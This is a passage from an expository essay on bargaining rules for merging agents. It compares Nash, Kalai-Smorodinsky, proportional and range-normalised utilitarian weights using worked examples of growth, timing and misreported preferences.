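The proof resembles Nash's. Rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and both ideals are 1, and suppose the line meets the frontier at (t, t). The four-sided figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (t, t) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so in a bargain over it alone, symmetry and efficiency lead to (t, t). The full feasible set contains this figure and has the same ideals, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than t there. Since (t, t) is on the frontier, neither can get more.

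The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not require comparing the size of one party's utility with the other's, because changing the units of either utility leaves each party's fraction of its possible gain the same. It does rely on the assumption that equal fractions are a fair basis for comparison. When disagreement leaves both parties with nothing, this fraction is the satisfaction listed in the table of weights and shares for R = 3.

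Growth can still hurt a party if it raises the other's ideal. Suppose both parties can get a utility of 1 together, and a new technology makes it possible to give the first party 2 and the second party nothing. The first party's ideal doubles, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives it twice as much utility as the second party. If lotteries between the old bargain and the new outcome are allowed, the first party gets 4/3 and the second gets 2/3. The second party loses a third of its utility because of an outcome it would never have accepted. Nash's rule leaves both parties at 1, since moving toward the new outcome reduces the product of their utilities.

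The monotonicity condition also fails with three parties, even if it covers only growth that leaves every party's ideal unchanged. Suppose a merged agent can fully satisfy the third party and either the first or the second, but can't fully satisfy the first two together. Any efficient bargain gives the third party a utility of 1. If the agent then becomes able to fully satisfy any two of the three, an efficient, symmetric rule gives each party 2/3. The third party's utility falls even though the set of possible outcomes has grown, so no rule for three parties can be efficient, symmetric and monotonic in this sense.

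### Kalai's proportional solution

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, proposed a simpler rule: the parties fix the ratio of their gains once, then always take the largest gains in that ratio that the feasible set allows. As the set grows, their gains either rise together or stay the same, so growth never hurts either party. In the technology example, if the parties have agreed to equal gains, both stay at 1.

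*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) compares bargaining rules by which kinds of growth in the set of possible outcomes can leave a party worse off. Nash's rule can do so even when neither party's ideal payoff, the most it could get from the bargain, changes. With two parties, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution leaves neither worse off in that case, and the equal-gains version of Kalai's solution leaves neither worse off however the set grows.

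The drawback is that the units of utility now matter. Kıbrıs's example is a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The country's utility is t, the EU's is 1 − t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. All three rules set the tariff at 1/2. Rewriting the EU's utility as 2(1 − t) doesn't change its preferences, or the tariff under Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But equal gains then require t = 2(1 − t), so the tariff rises to 2/3.

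To use Kalai's solution, the parties therefore have to agree on how much of one party's utility counts as equal to a unit of the other's. Merging agents could settle this by bargaining, but the number they chose would then matter as much as a fixed weight does. The solution can also be inefficient, because when one party can gain no more, keeping gains equal may require the other to forgo an improvement that would harm nobody.

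### The linear and saturating parties bargain again

For the linear and the saturating party, with R units to divide and nothing for either if they disagree, Nash's product is

(R − y) · y/(1+y).

It is largest when y² + 2y = R, which gives

y = √(1+R) − 1.

So the saturating party gets 1 unit when R is 3, 9 when R is 99, and 99 when R is 9,999.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same result. Let a be the linear party's satisfaction and b the saturating party's. Then a = (R − y)/R and b = y(1+R)/(R(1+y)), and eliminating y gives

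a + b − ab · R/(1+R) = 1.

Swapping a and b leaves this equation unchanged, so the frontier is symmetrical when utilities are scaled to make each party's best outcome 1. Any rule that is efficient, symmetrical and unaffected by the units of utility must then give the parties equal satisfaction. This result depends on these two utility functions. If Kıbrıs's candidate country has utility √t instead, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets it at 0.38.

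In the two-party example, fixed weights and repeated bargaining differ only in when the parties set the scale. Bargaining sets k, the saturating party's relative weight, to 1 + R, so bargaining again raises it from 4 at 3 units to 100 at 99 units and 10,000 at 9,999. If the parties had first merged at 99 units and then kept their weights fixed, the saturating party would get 9 units at every higher total.

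The table adds Kalai's solution, with the linear party's gain kept at 4 times the saturating party's, the ratio the parties agreed on at R = 3.

| Saturating party's units | R = 3 | R = 99 | R = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, k = 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, repeated | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Kalai, gains of 4 to 1 | 1 | 95 | 9,995 |

Repeated bargaining raises the saturating party's utility from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99. Compared with fixed weights, the linear party loses 8 of its 98 units at R = 99 and about 1 percent of its units at R = 9,999, where it still gets 99 percent of the resources.

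Under Kalai's solution, the saturating party instead takes nearly all of R as R grows, for tiny improvements in its utility. Its gain can never reach 1, so the linear party's gain can never reach 4 and rises only by small fractions of a unit. Neither party becomes worse off at any point, but the linear party would hardly accept this deal if it expected R to grow much.

New technology can change the results differently from new resources. Suppose R stays at 3, but a discovery lets the linear party get 4 units of utility from each unit of resources. With k fixed at 4, each unit of resources spent on the linear party now adds 4 to the compromise utility function. Spending on the saturating party never adds more than 4 per unit, even at the start, so that party loses the one unit of resources it had. If the parties bargain again by Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the saturating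 party keeps its unit, because multiplying the linear party's utility by 4 doesn't change how either rule divides the resources. Kalai's solution gives the saturating party about 2.3 units, and both parties' utilities rise.

The saturating party is at a disadvantage under repeated bargaining because it is risk-averse. Kıbrıs reports a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that a party does better under both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Each party therefore has a reason to understate its own risk aversion. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that under Nash's rule, each party does best by claiming the least risk-averse utility function that fits its ranking of the certain outcomes. When the parties are dividing a single good, they all claim linear utility functions and split the good equally.

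If the saturating party could convince the linear party that its utility was also linear, it would get 49.5 units instead of 9 at R = 99. Its true utility would rise from 0.9 to 0.98, and the linear party would lose almost half of its 90 units. At R = 9,999, the linear party would lose about 4,900 units, while the saturating party's utility would rise by less than 0.01. Dai's proposal that AIs check the merged agent during its construction would not detect the lie, since the agent could faithfully maximize the agreed sum even if one of the utility functions in it were false.

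### Agreeing before or after the feasible set is known

Parties who expect growth can agree on a plan now or wait and bargain when they know what is feasible. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), Myerson asked which rules make the timing irrelevant, or at least give nobody a reason to wait.

Suppose the feasible set will turn out to be S with probability p and T otherwise, and let F be the rule that selects an outcome. If the parties wait to bargain until they know the set, their expected utilities are p·F(S) + (1−p)·F(T). If they agree in advance, they can choose any plan that pairs one outcome from S with one from T. The expected utilities of all such plans form the set pS + (1−p)T, so the parties get F(pS + (1−p)T).

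Myerson's linearity condition requires the two results to be equal. He proved that any Pareto-optimal rule that meets it must be utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. His concavity condition is weaker and requires only that agreeing in advance gives every party at least as much as waiting. Any Pareto-optimal rule that meets both this condition and Nash's independence condition must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Egalitarian rules keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, as Kalai's solution does.

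A utilitarian rule passes because a plan has the highest expected weighted sum exactly when it has the highest weighted sum in each case, so the rule makes the same choices early or late. An egalitarian rule passes because, if the parties wait, their gains are in the agreed ratio in each case, so their average gains are too. They could have planned for those averages in advance, and may find a plan that is better for both.

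Other rules fail in an example with two equally likely cases. In one, a machine gives the first party a utility of 3 and the second party a utility of 1, with nothing to divide. In the other, there are 4 units of resources, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The table gives the first and second parties' expected utilities.

| Rule | Waiting | Agreeing in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, with ties split evenly | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
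| Equal gains | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Nash | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.33 and 1.67 |

If the parties wait and then use Nash's rule, they accept the machine's output in the first case and split the resources equally in the second. If they use the rule in advance, the second party gets 3 of the 4 units to make up for what the machine offers the first party. The first party would therefore prefer to wait and the second to settle now, so they would first have to bargain over when to apply the rule. Under the equal-gains rule, both parties do better by agreeing early, because waiting would force the first party to forgo two thirds of what the machine offers it.

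For merging agents, the theorem supports either fixed weights or a fixed ratio of gains. Both depend on the units of utility, so the parties must agree on a scale first. If they use Nash's rule to choose it, the date of that first bargain still matters, though fixed weights prevent later disputes about timing.

Repeated bargaining also misses some gains from trade, because k changes with R, while Borch's condition for an efficient treaty requires k to be constant. If R is equally likely to be 3 or 99, the saturating party would give up to 25 small units of resources when R is 99 in exchange for one when R is 3. The linear party would welcome that trade, and an agreement conditional on R would let them make it.

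Some later authors have looked for a rule that does not depend on the units of utility and also handles uncertainty consistently. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that neither Nash's rule nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes the choices that an agent with expected-utility preferences would make. He requires that randomizing between actions make a party neither better nor worse off, which leads to a rule that adds the parties' proportional gains. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* derives the same rule by replacing Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity. The rule's weights change with the feasible set, so it is not linear in Myerson's full sense and is compatible with his first theorem.

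### Resource monotonicity and the incentive to block growth

The conditions so far concern sets of utilities, but merging agents will often want to know what happens when they acquire more of a particular resource. In *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988), Moulin and Thomson required that an increase in total resources benefit everyone, or at least hurt nobody, which economists call resource monotonicity. This condition concerns each party's utility, not its share of the resources, so it isn't violated when the saturating party's share falls from a third to 1 percent under repeated bargaining.

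In the same year, Chun and Thomson studied bargaining rules for dividing goods and found that the number of goods matters. With one good, disagreement utilities of zero and marginal utility that never rises, Nash's rule is resource-monotonic. The rule equalizes the parties' ratios of marginal utility to gain. A party's ratio falls as it gets more. If the total grew and one party got less, its ratio would rise while the other's fell, and they would no longer be equal. So both parties must get more. Lahiri (1992), in *Resource Monotonicity of Bargaining Solutions*, finds under suitable assumptions that the main bargaining rules are also resource-monotonic when a single buyer faces a single seller and each cares about what the other consumes.

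With two resources, an increase in one can leave a party worse off. Suppose a merged agent has 100 units of metal and 20 of fuel. The first party wants items that take one unit of each, and the second wants items that take one unit of metal and no fuel. Each party's utility is the number of its items. Nash's rule has the agent make 20 items for the first party, which is all the fuel allows, and 80 for the second. If the fuel supply then rises to 100, the rule gives each party 50 items. The second party loses 30 items because the agent has more fuel, which that party doesn't use.

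The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution reduces the second party's share from about 83 items to 50. Fixed weights can reduce it even more. If the first party's weight is slightly higher than the second's, the agent makes 20 items for the first party and 80 for the second while fuel is scarce, but all 100 for the first party once there is enough fuel.

The second party would give up as many as 30 of its 80 items to stop the agent from acquiring the fuel. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, point out that anyone in this position has a reason to destroy resources or prevent growth. They compare this to farmers burning crops to raise the price, and cite Aumann and Peleg's 1974 paradox, in which a person gains by throwing away some of their own goods. Parties that lose from growth can obstruct discoveries if they keep a say over which technologies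 their merged agent develops.

Moulin and Thomson proved that no rule can be Pareto-optimal, be resource-monotonic, and leave each party at least as well off as an equal division of every good would. The metal and fuel example shows why. With 20 units of fuel, any efficient plan makes at least 80 items for the second party, so resource monotonicity requires that it still get at least 80 when fuel increases. But with 100 units of fuel, the first party could make 50 items from an equal share of both goods, so it must get at least 50. Meeting both requirements would take 130 units of metal, which is more than there is. Moulin and Thomson also showed that Pareto optimality and resource monotonicity conflict with a weaker fairness requirement, that no party consume more of every good than another does.

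### Why Nash's rule passes when utilities are additive

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's own result is more favorable to Nash's rule. They study cake-cutting, the division of a resource such as land or time whose parts different people value differently. They assume utilities are additive, so a piece adds the same amount to a party's utility whatever else that party has. They enlarge the cake and check whether anyone ends up worse off.

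Many familiar procedures fail this test. In one example, Alice cuts a stretch of riverbank into two pieces that she values equally, and Bob chooses one. Bob most values the land around the 3.5-kilometer mark. With 5 kilometers to divide, Alice cuts at 3 kilometers, and Bob takes the eastern piece, which is worth about 7.53 to him. When another kilometer becomes available in the east, Alice moves her cut to about 3.65. The new cut splits the land Bob most values, so his better piece is now worth only 6.11.

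In this setting, Nash's rule never makes anyone worse off when the cake grows, which means it is resource-monotonic. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai also prove that, among rules that maximize a sum of some increasing function of the parties' values, only Nash's rule is resource-monotonic, gives each of n parties at least 1/n of the cake by its own valuation, and always determines how much each party's piece is worth to it. Fixed weights are also resource-monotonic, because extra cake doesn't change who values each existing piece most after weighting, but they can leave a party with nothing.

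The result doesn't contradict Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, where Nash's rule cut the second party's utility from 0.75 to 0.7, because no extra piece of cake could produce that example. A party's ideal is the value of the whole cake, and both ideals stayed at 1. With additive utilities, the extra piece would therefore be worth nothing to either party and couldn't have moved the frontier.

Prices help explain why nobody loses from a larger cake when utilities are additive. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show that Nash's rule gives the same result as a market in which everyone has the same budget and prices are set so that the budgets together buy exactly the whole cake. When the cake grows, the same budgets have to cover more of it, so the price of the old pieces can't rise, and everyone can still afford what they had. Metal and fuel are different because the first party needs them together.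 As fuel becomes plentiful, that party spends more of its budget on metal, which raises the price of metal. The second party could buy 80 units of metal before, but can buy only 50 afterwards.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai also test rules that make the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Such a rule is resource-monotonic if it uses absolute utilities, as Kalai's solution does, but it may give a party less than 1/n of the cake by that party's own valuation. If it instead uses fractions of each party's value for the whole cake, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does, every party gets at least 1/n but may lose when the cake grows. *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2016) gives resource monotonicity as one reason to prefer equal-budget markets to egalitarian division.

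The positive result for goods doesn't extend to "bads" such as chores and debts, which a merged agent might also take over from its parties. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) considers goods and bads together. It shows that when there are only bads to divide, no rule that always selects a single result can be resource-monotonic and also leave everyone at least as well off as with an equal share of every item. So under a single-result rule with that guarantee, reducing a debt can hurt someone, even when utilities are additive.

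The saturating party's utility isn't additive, since a second unit of the resource is worth less to it than the first. This party can't lose in the two-party example because there is only one resource, but it could lose if the linear party's goals depended on a second resource that became more abundant.

Parties who can't agree on any scale of utility could take turns picking items, as sports teams do when they draft new players. Coreno and Balbuzanov (2026) study these drafts in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules*, using only each team's ranking of the players. They find that drafts are resource-monotonic, so no team is worse off when more players become available. But a team can sometimes gain by passing over its favorite player if it knows that no other team will pick him. Rankings also don't show how much more one party would gain from an item than another would.

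## Scaling utilities by best and worst outcome, from 1998 to 2026

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution select an outcome, and the weights follow from it. Merging parties could instead set the weights directly, after putting their utilities on a common scale. With range normalization, each party's worst outcome counts 0 and its best counts 1. A merged agent that then adds up the rescaled utilities with equal weights follows a rule that economists call relative utilitarianism. In the original units, each party's weight is

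1/(best − worst).

The units of each utility make no difference, as with the weights implied by Nash's rule. Range voting works in much the same way. Each voter scores every candidate from 0 to 1, and the highest total wins.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so this way of choosing them needs a justification. Since 1998, economists have derived it from several sets of conditions.

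### Making either party's victory count the same

Suppose each of two parties likes best the outcome that the other likes least. Weights of 1/(best − worst) make the merged agent indifferent between these two outcomes, because each outcome gives one party a scaled utility of 1 and the other 0. Conversely, if the parties insist that the agent be indifferent between these outcomes, the weights must be in this ratio.

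*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) builds on this idea. It studies policies for dividing whatever resources a society turns out to have. Its main axiom is that everyone agrees that always giving everything to one person is equally bad, whoever that person is. The best policy then maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is 1 divided by the most utility that person could get from the society's resources.

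Because such a policy covers every possible total, it can use one set of weights for all of them. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or 99, and we scale each party's utility by its expected utility from always getting everything. That is 51 for the linear party and 0.87 for the saturating party, so k is about 58.6. The saturating party gets all 3 units when R is 3 and 6.7 units when R is 99. Its expected utility is 0.81, and the linear party's is 46.2. If the parties instead wait to learn R and scale by that total alone, the saturating party expects only 0.7 and the linear party 46. Both do better with the single scale because it keeps k the same in both cases, as Borch's condition for an efficient treaty requires.

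*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) describes how Karni reached the same weights in a different way in 1998. Karni assumed that a given chance of one's best outcome, with one's worst outcome otherwise, is worth the same to everybody. An impartial observer must then be indifferent to any change in which one person gains exactly as much on this scale as another loses. The result is a sum of utility functions, each weighted by the inverse of its range.

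Karni and Weymark's own version is simpler. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the equivalent change in the probability of getting their best outcome. Suppose moving from option q to option p is worth as much to Ann as a 20-point rise in that probability, and moving back is worth the same 20 points to Bob. Impartiality requires the group to be indifferent between p and q. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, Ann's weight times 0.2 must then equal Bob's weight times 0.2, so the weights on their rescaled utilities are equal.

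Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure is an ethical choice and describe their arguments for it as contentious. The measure treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if some can enjoy life far more than others. In a merger, the linear party might object because, with 9,999 units available, the measure counts its best outcome as no more important than the best outcome of a party that is already 99 percent satisfied with 99 units.

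### Conditions adapted from Arrow

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, started from Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions: the group ranking is complete, has no cycles and respects unanimity, no individual is a dictator, and the group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Nash's condition of the same name, which compares the bargains made over a larger and a smaller feasible set.

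*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example of why Arrow's condition may be too strong. One party values three options at 1, 0 and α, and the other values them at 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition requires the group to rank the options the same way for every α between 0 and 1, because neither party's order of preference changes. But it seems reasonable to put the third option last when α is close to 0 and first when α is close to 1.

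Dhillon and Mertens therefore dropped the requirement that the group ignore how strong preferences are. They kept a weaker condition, that preferences over redundant alternatives must not affect how the group ranks the rest. An alternative is redundant if there is a lottery over the others that every party considers equally good. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with weakened versions of Arrow's other conditions.

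Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule in steps that show which other weights each condition excludes. They begin with any weighted sum of the rescaled utilities. Separability requires the rate at which the group trades off two parties' utilities to depend only on those parties' preferences. This prevents the group from giving someone extra weight for being in a minority. The condition about redundant alternatives then makes each party's weight a constant, so the group can't give a party less weight for having bad taste. Anonymity makes the constants equal. The proof needs at least three parties and more than six times as many alternatives as parties, so it doesn't cover a merger of two, though Karni and Weymark's proof does.

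Brandl extends the result to three or more parties with different beliefs. The group averages their probabilities and adds up their range-normalized utilities, much as Dai suggested for merging AIs. The group still can't make Alice and Bob's bet on the color of the cake. Brandl accepts this, because the proof's unanimity condition covers only options whose relevant probabilities the parties agree on.

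### Peitler and Schlag's impossibility result

In these theorems, it isn't always clear which outcomes set the scale. Peitler and Schlag address this with their distinction between feasible and conceivable outcomes. They start with three demands. The group's preferences must obey expected utility theory, respect unanimity, and stay the same if the parties swap preferences. They then add two restrictions on what information the group can use:

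- Its ranking of feasible outcomes can't depend on anyone's preferences over outcomes that aren't feasible. This is their version of Arrow's condition.
- Removing an outcome from the feasible set can't change how the group ranks the remaining ones. Arrow assumed this without stating it, and Peitler and Schlag call it menu independence.

No rule satisfies all five conditions. Suppose the feasible outcomes are (10, 0), (8, 6), (4, 9) and (0, 10), where the first number is the first party's utility and the second is the second party's. By menu independence, the group must rank any two of these outcomes as it would if only those two were feasible. Under Arrow's condition, it can then use only the fact that the first party prefers one and the second party prefers the other. The parties' positions are symmetric, so the group must be indifferent. This applies to every pair, so all four outcomes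 tie.

But a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each party an expected utility of 5. Both would rather have (8, 6), so the group must prefer (8, 6) to the flip. Under expected utility theory, a flip between two tied outcomes is exactly as good as either of them. Since (8, 6) is tied with both, the group must also rank it equal to the flip, so the conditions contradict each other.

### Scaling by feasible or by conceivable outcomes

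Peitler and Schlag's solution depends on comparable alternatives. An outcome is comparable to a set if no party finds it better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it. In other words, each party would be indifferent between the outcome and some lottery over the set, though the lottery can be different for each party. An outcome of (9, 9) is comparable to the four above, because each party finds it as good as a 90 percent chance of its favorite and a 10 percent chance of its least favorite. It isn't redundant, since no single lottery over the four gives both parties 9.

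Their first theorem keeps Arrow's condition and weakens menu independence. Under the weaker version, removing an outcome from the feasible set must leave the ranking of the others unchanged only if the removed outcome is comparable to them. The only rule that meets these conditions scales each party's utility by that party's best and worst feasible outcomes and adds the results.

The second theorem keeps menu independence but weakens Arrow's condition, so preferences over infeasible outcomes can affect the group's ranking unless those outcomes are comparable to the rest. The resulting rule also adds up scaled utilities, but it scales them using each party's best and worst conceivable outcomes. Both theorems require at least 2n + 4 conceivable outcomes for n parties, or eight for two parties.

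The proofs use the idea of equally good victories. For each party, Peitler and Schlag add an outcome that is best for that party and worst for everyone else. They show that the group must be indifferent among these outcomes, which makes the weights on the scaled utilities equal. Since the added outcomes are comparable to the originals, removing them changes nothing.

Peitler and Schlag also show that if we drop the requirement to treat the parties alike, any fixed positive weights on the scaled utilities meet the other conditions. A 60-40 merger between parties of unequal strength therefore has a definite meaning. If the linear party has 60 percent of the weight after scaling and R is 3, k is 2.67 instead of 4, and the saturating party gets 0.63 units instead of 1.

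The original weights change with technology under the first rule and stay fixed under the second. Peitler and Schlag recommend the first for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what is achievable. They recommend the second for policymakers who make a series of decisions and want to be consistent over time. A merged agent is in both situations, since its parties bargain once and it then makes decisions for as long as it exists.

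The second rule works well when there are natural limits to what could happen. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a seller with no production costs can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists usually measure a buyer's benefit by how much more they would have been willing to pay. By that measure, the single price is better, raising the total benefit from $71,250 to $82,500. Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's benefit as a fraction of what it would get at a price of zero. The single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices are better by this measure.

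### How growth changes the weights

Under the first rule, a new outcome changes the weights only if a party finds it better than its previous best or worse than its previous worst. If the new outcome lies between these extremes for every party, the merged agent may choose it, but its ranking of the older outcomes stays the same. A new best outcome widens the party's range, which lowers its weight per unit of utility.

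The linear party's range is R and the saturating party's is R/(1+R), so their weights are 1/R and (1+R)/R, and

k = 1 + R.

Repeated bargaining by Nash's rule gave the same k, so the saturating party gets the same amounts here. Nearly all of the change in k comes from the linear party, whose weight falls from 1/3 to 1/9,999 as R grows. The saturating party's weight falls only from 1.33 to about 1.

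The two methods don't always agree. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, one party gets utility a^(2/5) from a share a of a resource, and the rest goes to a second party whose utility is linear. The first party receives 35 percent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, 29 percent under Nash's rule and 22 percent under relative utilitarianism. A merged agent that maximizes the sum of the scaled utilities keeps moving resources to the linear party as long as that party gains more scaled utility than the other loses.

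The shape of a party's utility function also determines whether it keeps its share as total resources grow. The table shows the share that three parties would each get in a merger with the linear party if the weights were rescaled at each total.

| Other party's utility | R = 3 | R = 99 | R = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root, 2√y | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Logarithmic, log(1+y) | 39% | 21% | 11% |
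| Saturating, y/(1+y) | 33% | 9% | 1% |

With fixed weights, all three shares would fall toward zero. Rescaling lets the square-root party keep a quarter of everything.

### An outcome that nobody chooses

Rescaling can also hurt the party whose options improve. In the earlier example with four outcomes, both utilities run from 0 to 10, and the merged agent picks (8, 6). If a new technology makes (30, 0) feasible, the first party's range triples, so each unit of its utility counts a third as much as before.

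| Outcome | Sum before | Sum after |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| (8, 6) | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| (4, 9) | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| (0, 10) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (30, 0) | not feasible | 1.00 |

The merged agent now picks (4, 9). The first party's utility falls from 8 to 4 because of an outcome that the agent doesn't choose, so the first party would rather that nobody had invented the technology. The second party's utility rises from 6 to 9.

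Any new outcome that gives the first party more than 13.3 and the second party nothing has this effect. If it gives the first party more than 40, the compromise outcomes all score below 1, and the agent is indifferent to which party wins completely.

Fixed weights would instead have left the second party with nothing, because any weights that led the agent to pick (8, 6) before the change would lead it to pick (30, 0) afterwards. Rescaling prevents this but overcorrects. A lottery with a one-sixth chance of (30, 0) and a five-sixths chance of (4, 9) would give the parties expected utilities of 8.33 and 7.5, so both could have gained from the technology. With lotteries available, Nash's rule would give them 15 and 5.2.

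The second theorem's rule avoids a sudden change if the parties considered (30, 0) when they merged. But the agent then picks (4, 9) from the start, so the first party gets less utility because of a technology that may never be developed.

### Whether irrelevant outcomes should count

An outcome can affect the weights even if it is worse than the alternatives for everyone. If the new outcome is (−20, 0) instead of (30, 0), the first party's range still grows to 30, and the agent still switches to (4, 9). Finding a new way to harm the first party therefore lowers that party's weight, even though the merged agent would never choose that harm. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) reports that Arrow objected to this feature of 0-to-1 scaling and called the method "extremely unsatisfactory".

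As a remedy, Gonczarowski and Segev propose scaling each party's utility by its best and worst outcomes on the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal options. They prove from six axioms that this is the only suitable scale for measuring how far an option falls short of the best available one. With this scale, the merged agent would still pick (8, 6) if (−20, 0) were added, because (−20, 0) isn't on the frontier. Adding (30, 0), which is on the frontier, would still make the agent switch to (4, 9).

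For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag leave out any outcome that is worse for some party than disagreement. If disagreement gives each party 2, this excludes (30, 0), so the agent still chooses (8, 6). Excluding such outcomes doesn't help if the parties can use lotteries, because the second party would accept some lotteries between (30, 0) and (4, 9), and these widen the first party's range enough to bring back the switch.

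Peitler and Schlag answer Arrow's objection by arguing that context should count. They use an example from the economist David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer option x, which gives each of the four 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers option y, which saves that child from a fatal illness. A good decision must take into account how little one extra toy matters to the four, which we can see by comparing it with other possible outcomes, such as one of them dying. Dhillon and Mertens's abstract quotes a similar argument that Arrow's condition "must be violated" if we compare people's utilities using only their preferences.

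The example supports scaling by conceivable outcomes and counts against scaling by feasible ones. If x and y are the only feasible options, the first theorem's rule gives each child a utility of 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other. Option x then wins by 4 to 1, and the fifth child dies. The rule can't use the information about the toys because it still satisfies Arrow's condition.

Peitler and Schlag rely on an example from the economist Amartya Sen to justify letting the feasible set matter. A polite guest may decline the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two. The example is a weaker argument for changing a merged agent's weights, because the guest cares about leaving someone else without an apple, and a full description of the outcomes would include that. In the example with four outcomes, the utilities already include everything that the parties care about, so adding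 (30, 0) gives no new information about how they compare (8, 6) with (4, 9). The argument for rescaling has to be that a fair compromise depends on what each party could have had.

### Misstating the extremes

Parties can gain by lying about their best and worst outcomes. Once (30, 0) is feasible, the first party could claim to value it no more than (10, 0). Its reported range would shrink back to 10, the agent would return to (8, 6), and the party's true utility would be 8 instead of 4. The second party could try to expose the lie by offering a choice between (10, 0) for certain and a coin flip between (30, 0) and (0, 10). The first party prefers the flip, but it could keep up the lie by choosing (10, 0).

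A party can also gain by exaggerating its preferences. If only the original four outcomes are feasible, the second party could claim that (8, 6) is as bad as its worst outcome and (4, 9) as good as its best. The agent would then choose (4, 9). The first party could respond by claiming that (8, 6) is as good as its best outcome and (4, 9) as bad as its worst. If both parties lie, all four outcomes score 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the compromises to either extreme.

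The results are less chaotic when the parties are dividing goods and can only claim utility functions whose marginal utility never rises. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, treats the choice of what to report as a game. Sobel proves that an equilibrium of this game can produce any allocation that would result from the parties' true preferences in essentially a market where everyone has the same budget. In an equilibrium, no party could gain by changing its own report. Under some further conditions, equilibria in which parties don't randomize their reports produce only these allocations.

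With a single resource, equal budgets give each party an equal share. Misreporting under Nash's rule leads to the same result, so parties who expect each other to lie might agree on equal budgets from the start and avoid reporting utilities.

### Utilities without a maximum

Range normalization requires every party to have a best and a worst outcome, or at least an upper and a lower bound on its utility. Brandl assumes that utilities are bounded. Peitler and Schlag extend their theorems to infinitely many outcomes, but only for parties with a best and a worst conceivable outcome. Such a party may still have no best feasible outcome, for example if it wants as much of something as possible and can have any amount below 1 but not 1 itself. Peitler and Schlag then scale by the bound that its utility approaches.

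If resources are unlimited, the saturating party has no best outcome, but adding an imaginary outcome worth exactly 1 solves the problem. No such addition works for the linear party, whose range is finite only if the parties set a limit on R.

Under the first rule, this limit is the current total. Under the second, the parties must agree on the largest total they consider conceivable. If that total is M, then k is 1 + M whatever R turns out to be, and the saturating party gets the first √(1+M) − 1 units.

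| Saturating party's units | R = 3 | R = 99 | R = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by the current total | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Scaled by M = 99 | 3 | 9 | beyond the limit |
| Scaled by M = 9,999 | 3 | 99 | 99 |
| Scaled by M = 999,999 | 3 | 99 | 999 |

If the largest total the parties consider conceivable is 9,999 units, the linear party gets nothing until there are more than 99 units. A higher limit raises this threshold. Without any limit, the linear party's weight falls to zero and the saturating party gets everything, contrary to the common worry that linear parties will dominate in a large universe. The linear party would argue for a low limit and the saturating party for a high one, and a discovery that makes larger totals conceivable would reopen the argument.

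Two parties whose utilities have no maximum can sometimes avoid this problem. If one party's utility is x and the other's is 2y, their ranges are M and 2M, so the ratio of their weights is the same for every M. But if the second party's utility is 2√y, its range grows only with the square root of M. The merged agent then gives the second party the first M/4 units, so doubling M from 100 to 200 raises that amount from 25 units to 50, even if the agent never has more than 50 units to divide.

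## 2012 to 2018: weights for merging agents, and deals made before resources are known

Range normalization gives two parties the same say in a merger, no matter how unequal their resources are. In *Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong describes how a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute looked for a single way to settle negotiations and merge competing moral theories. A weighted sum of utilities seemed right to them, but every way of choosing the weights had flaws. Range normalization had the most good properties, though Armstrong called it "a very silly one". None of the methods took the parties' power into account, and a much stronger party would reject weights that ignored it.

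### Measuring utility by what control is worth

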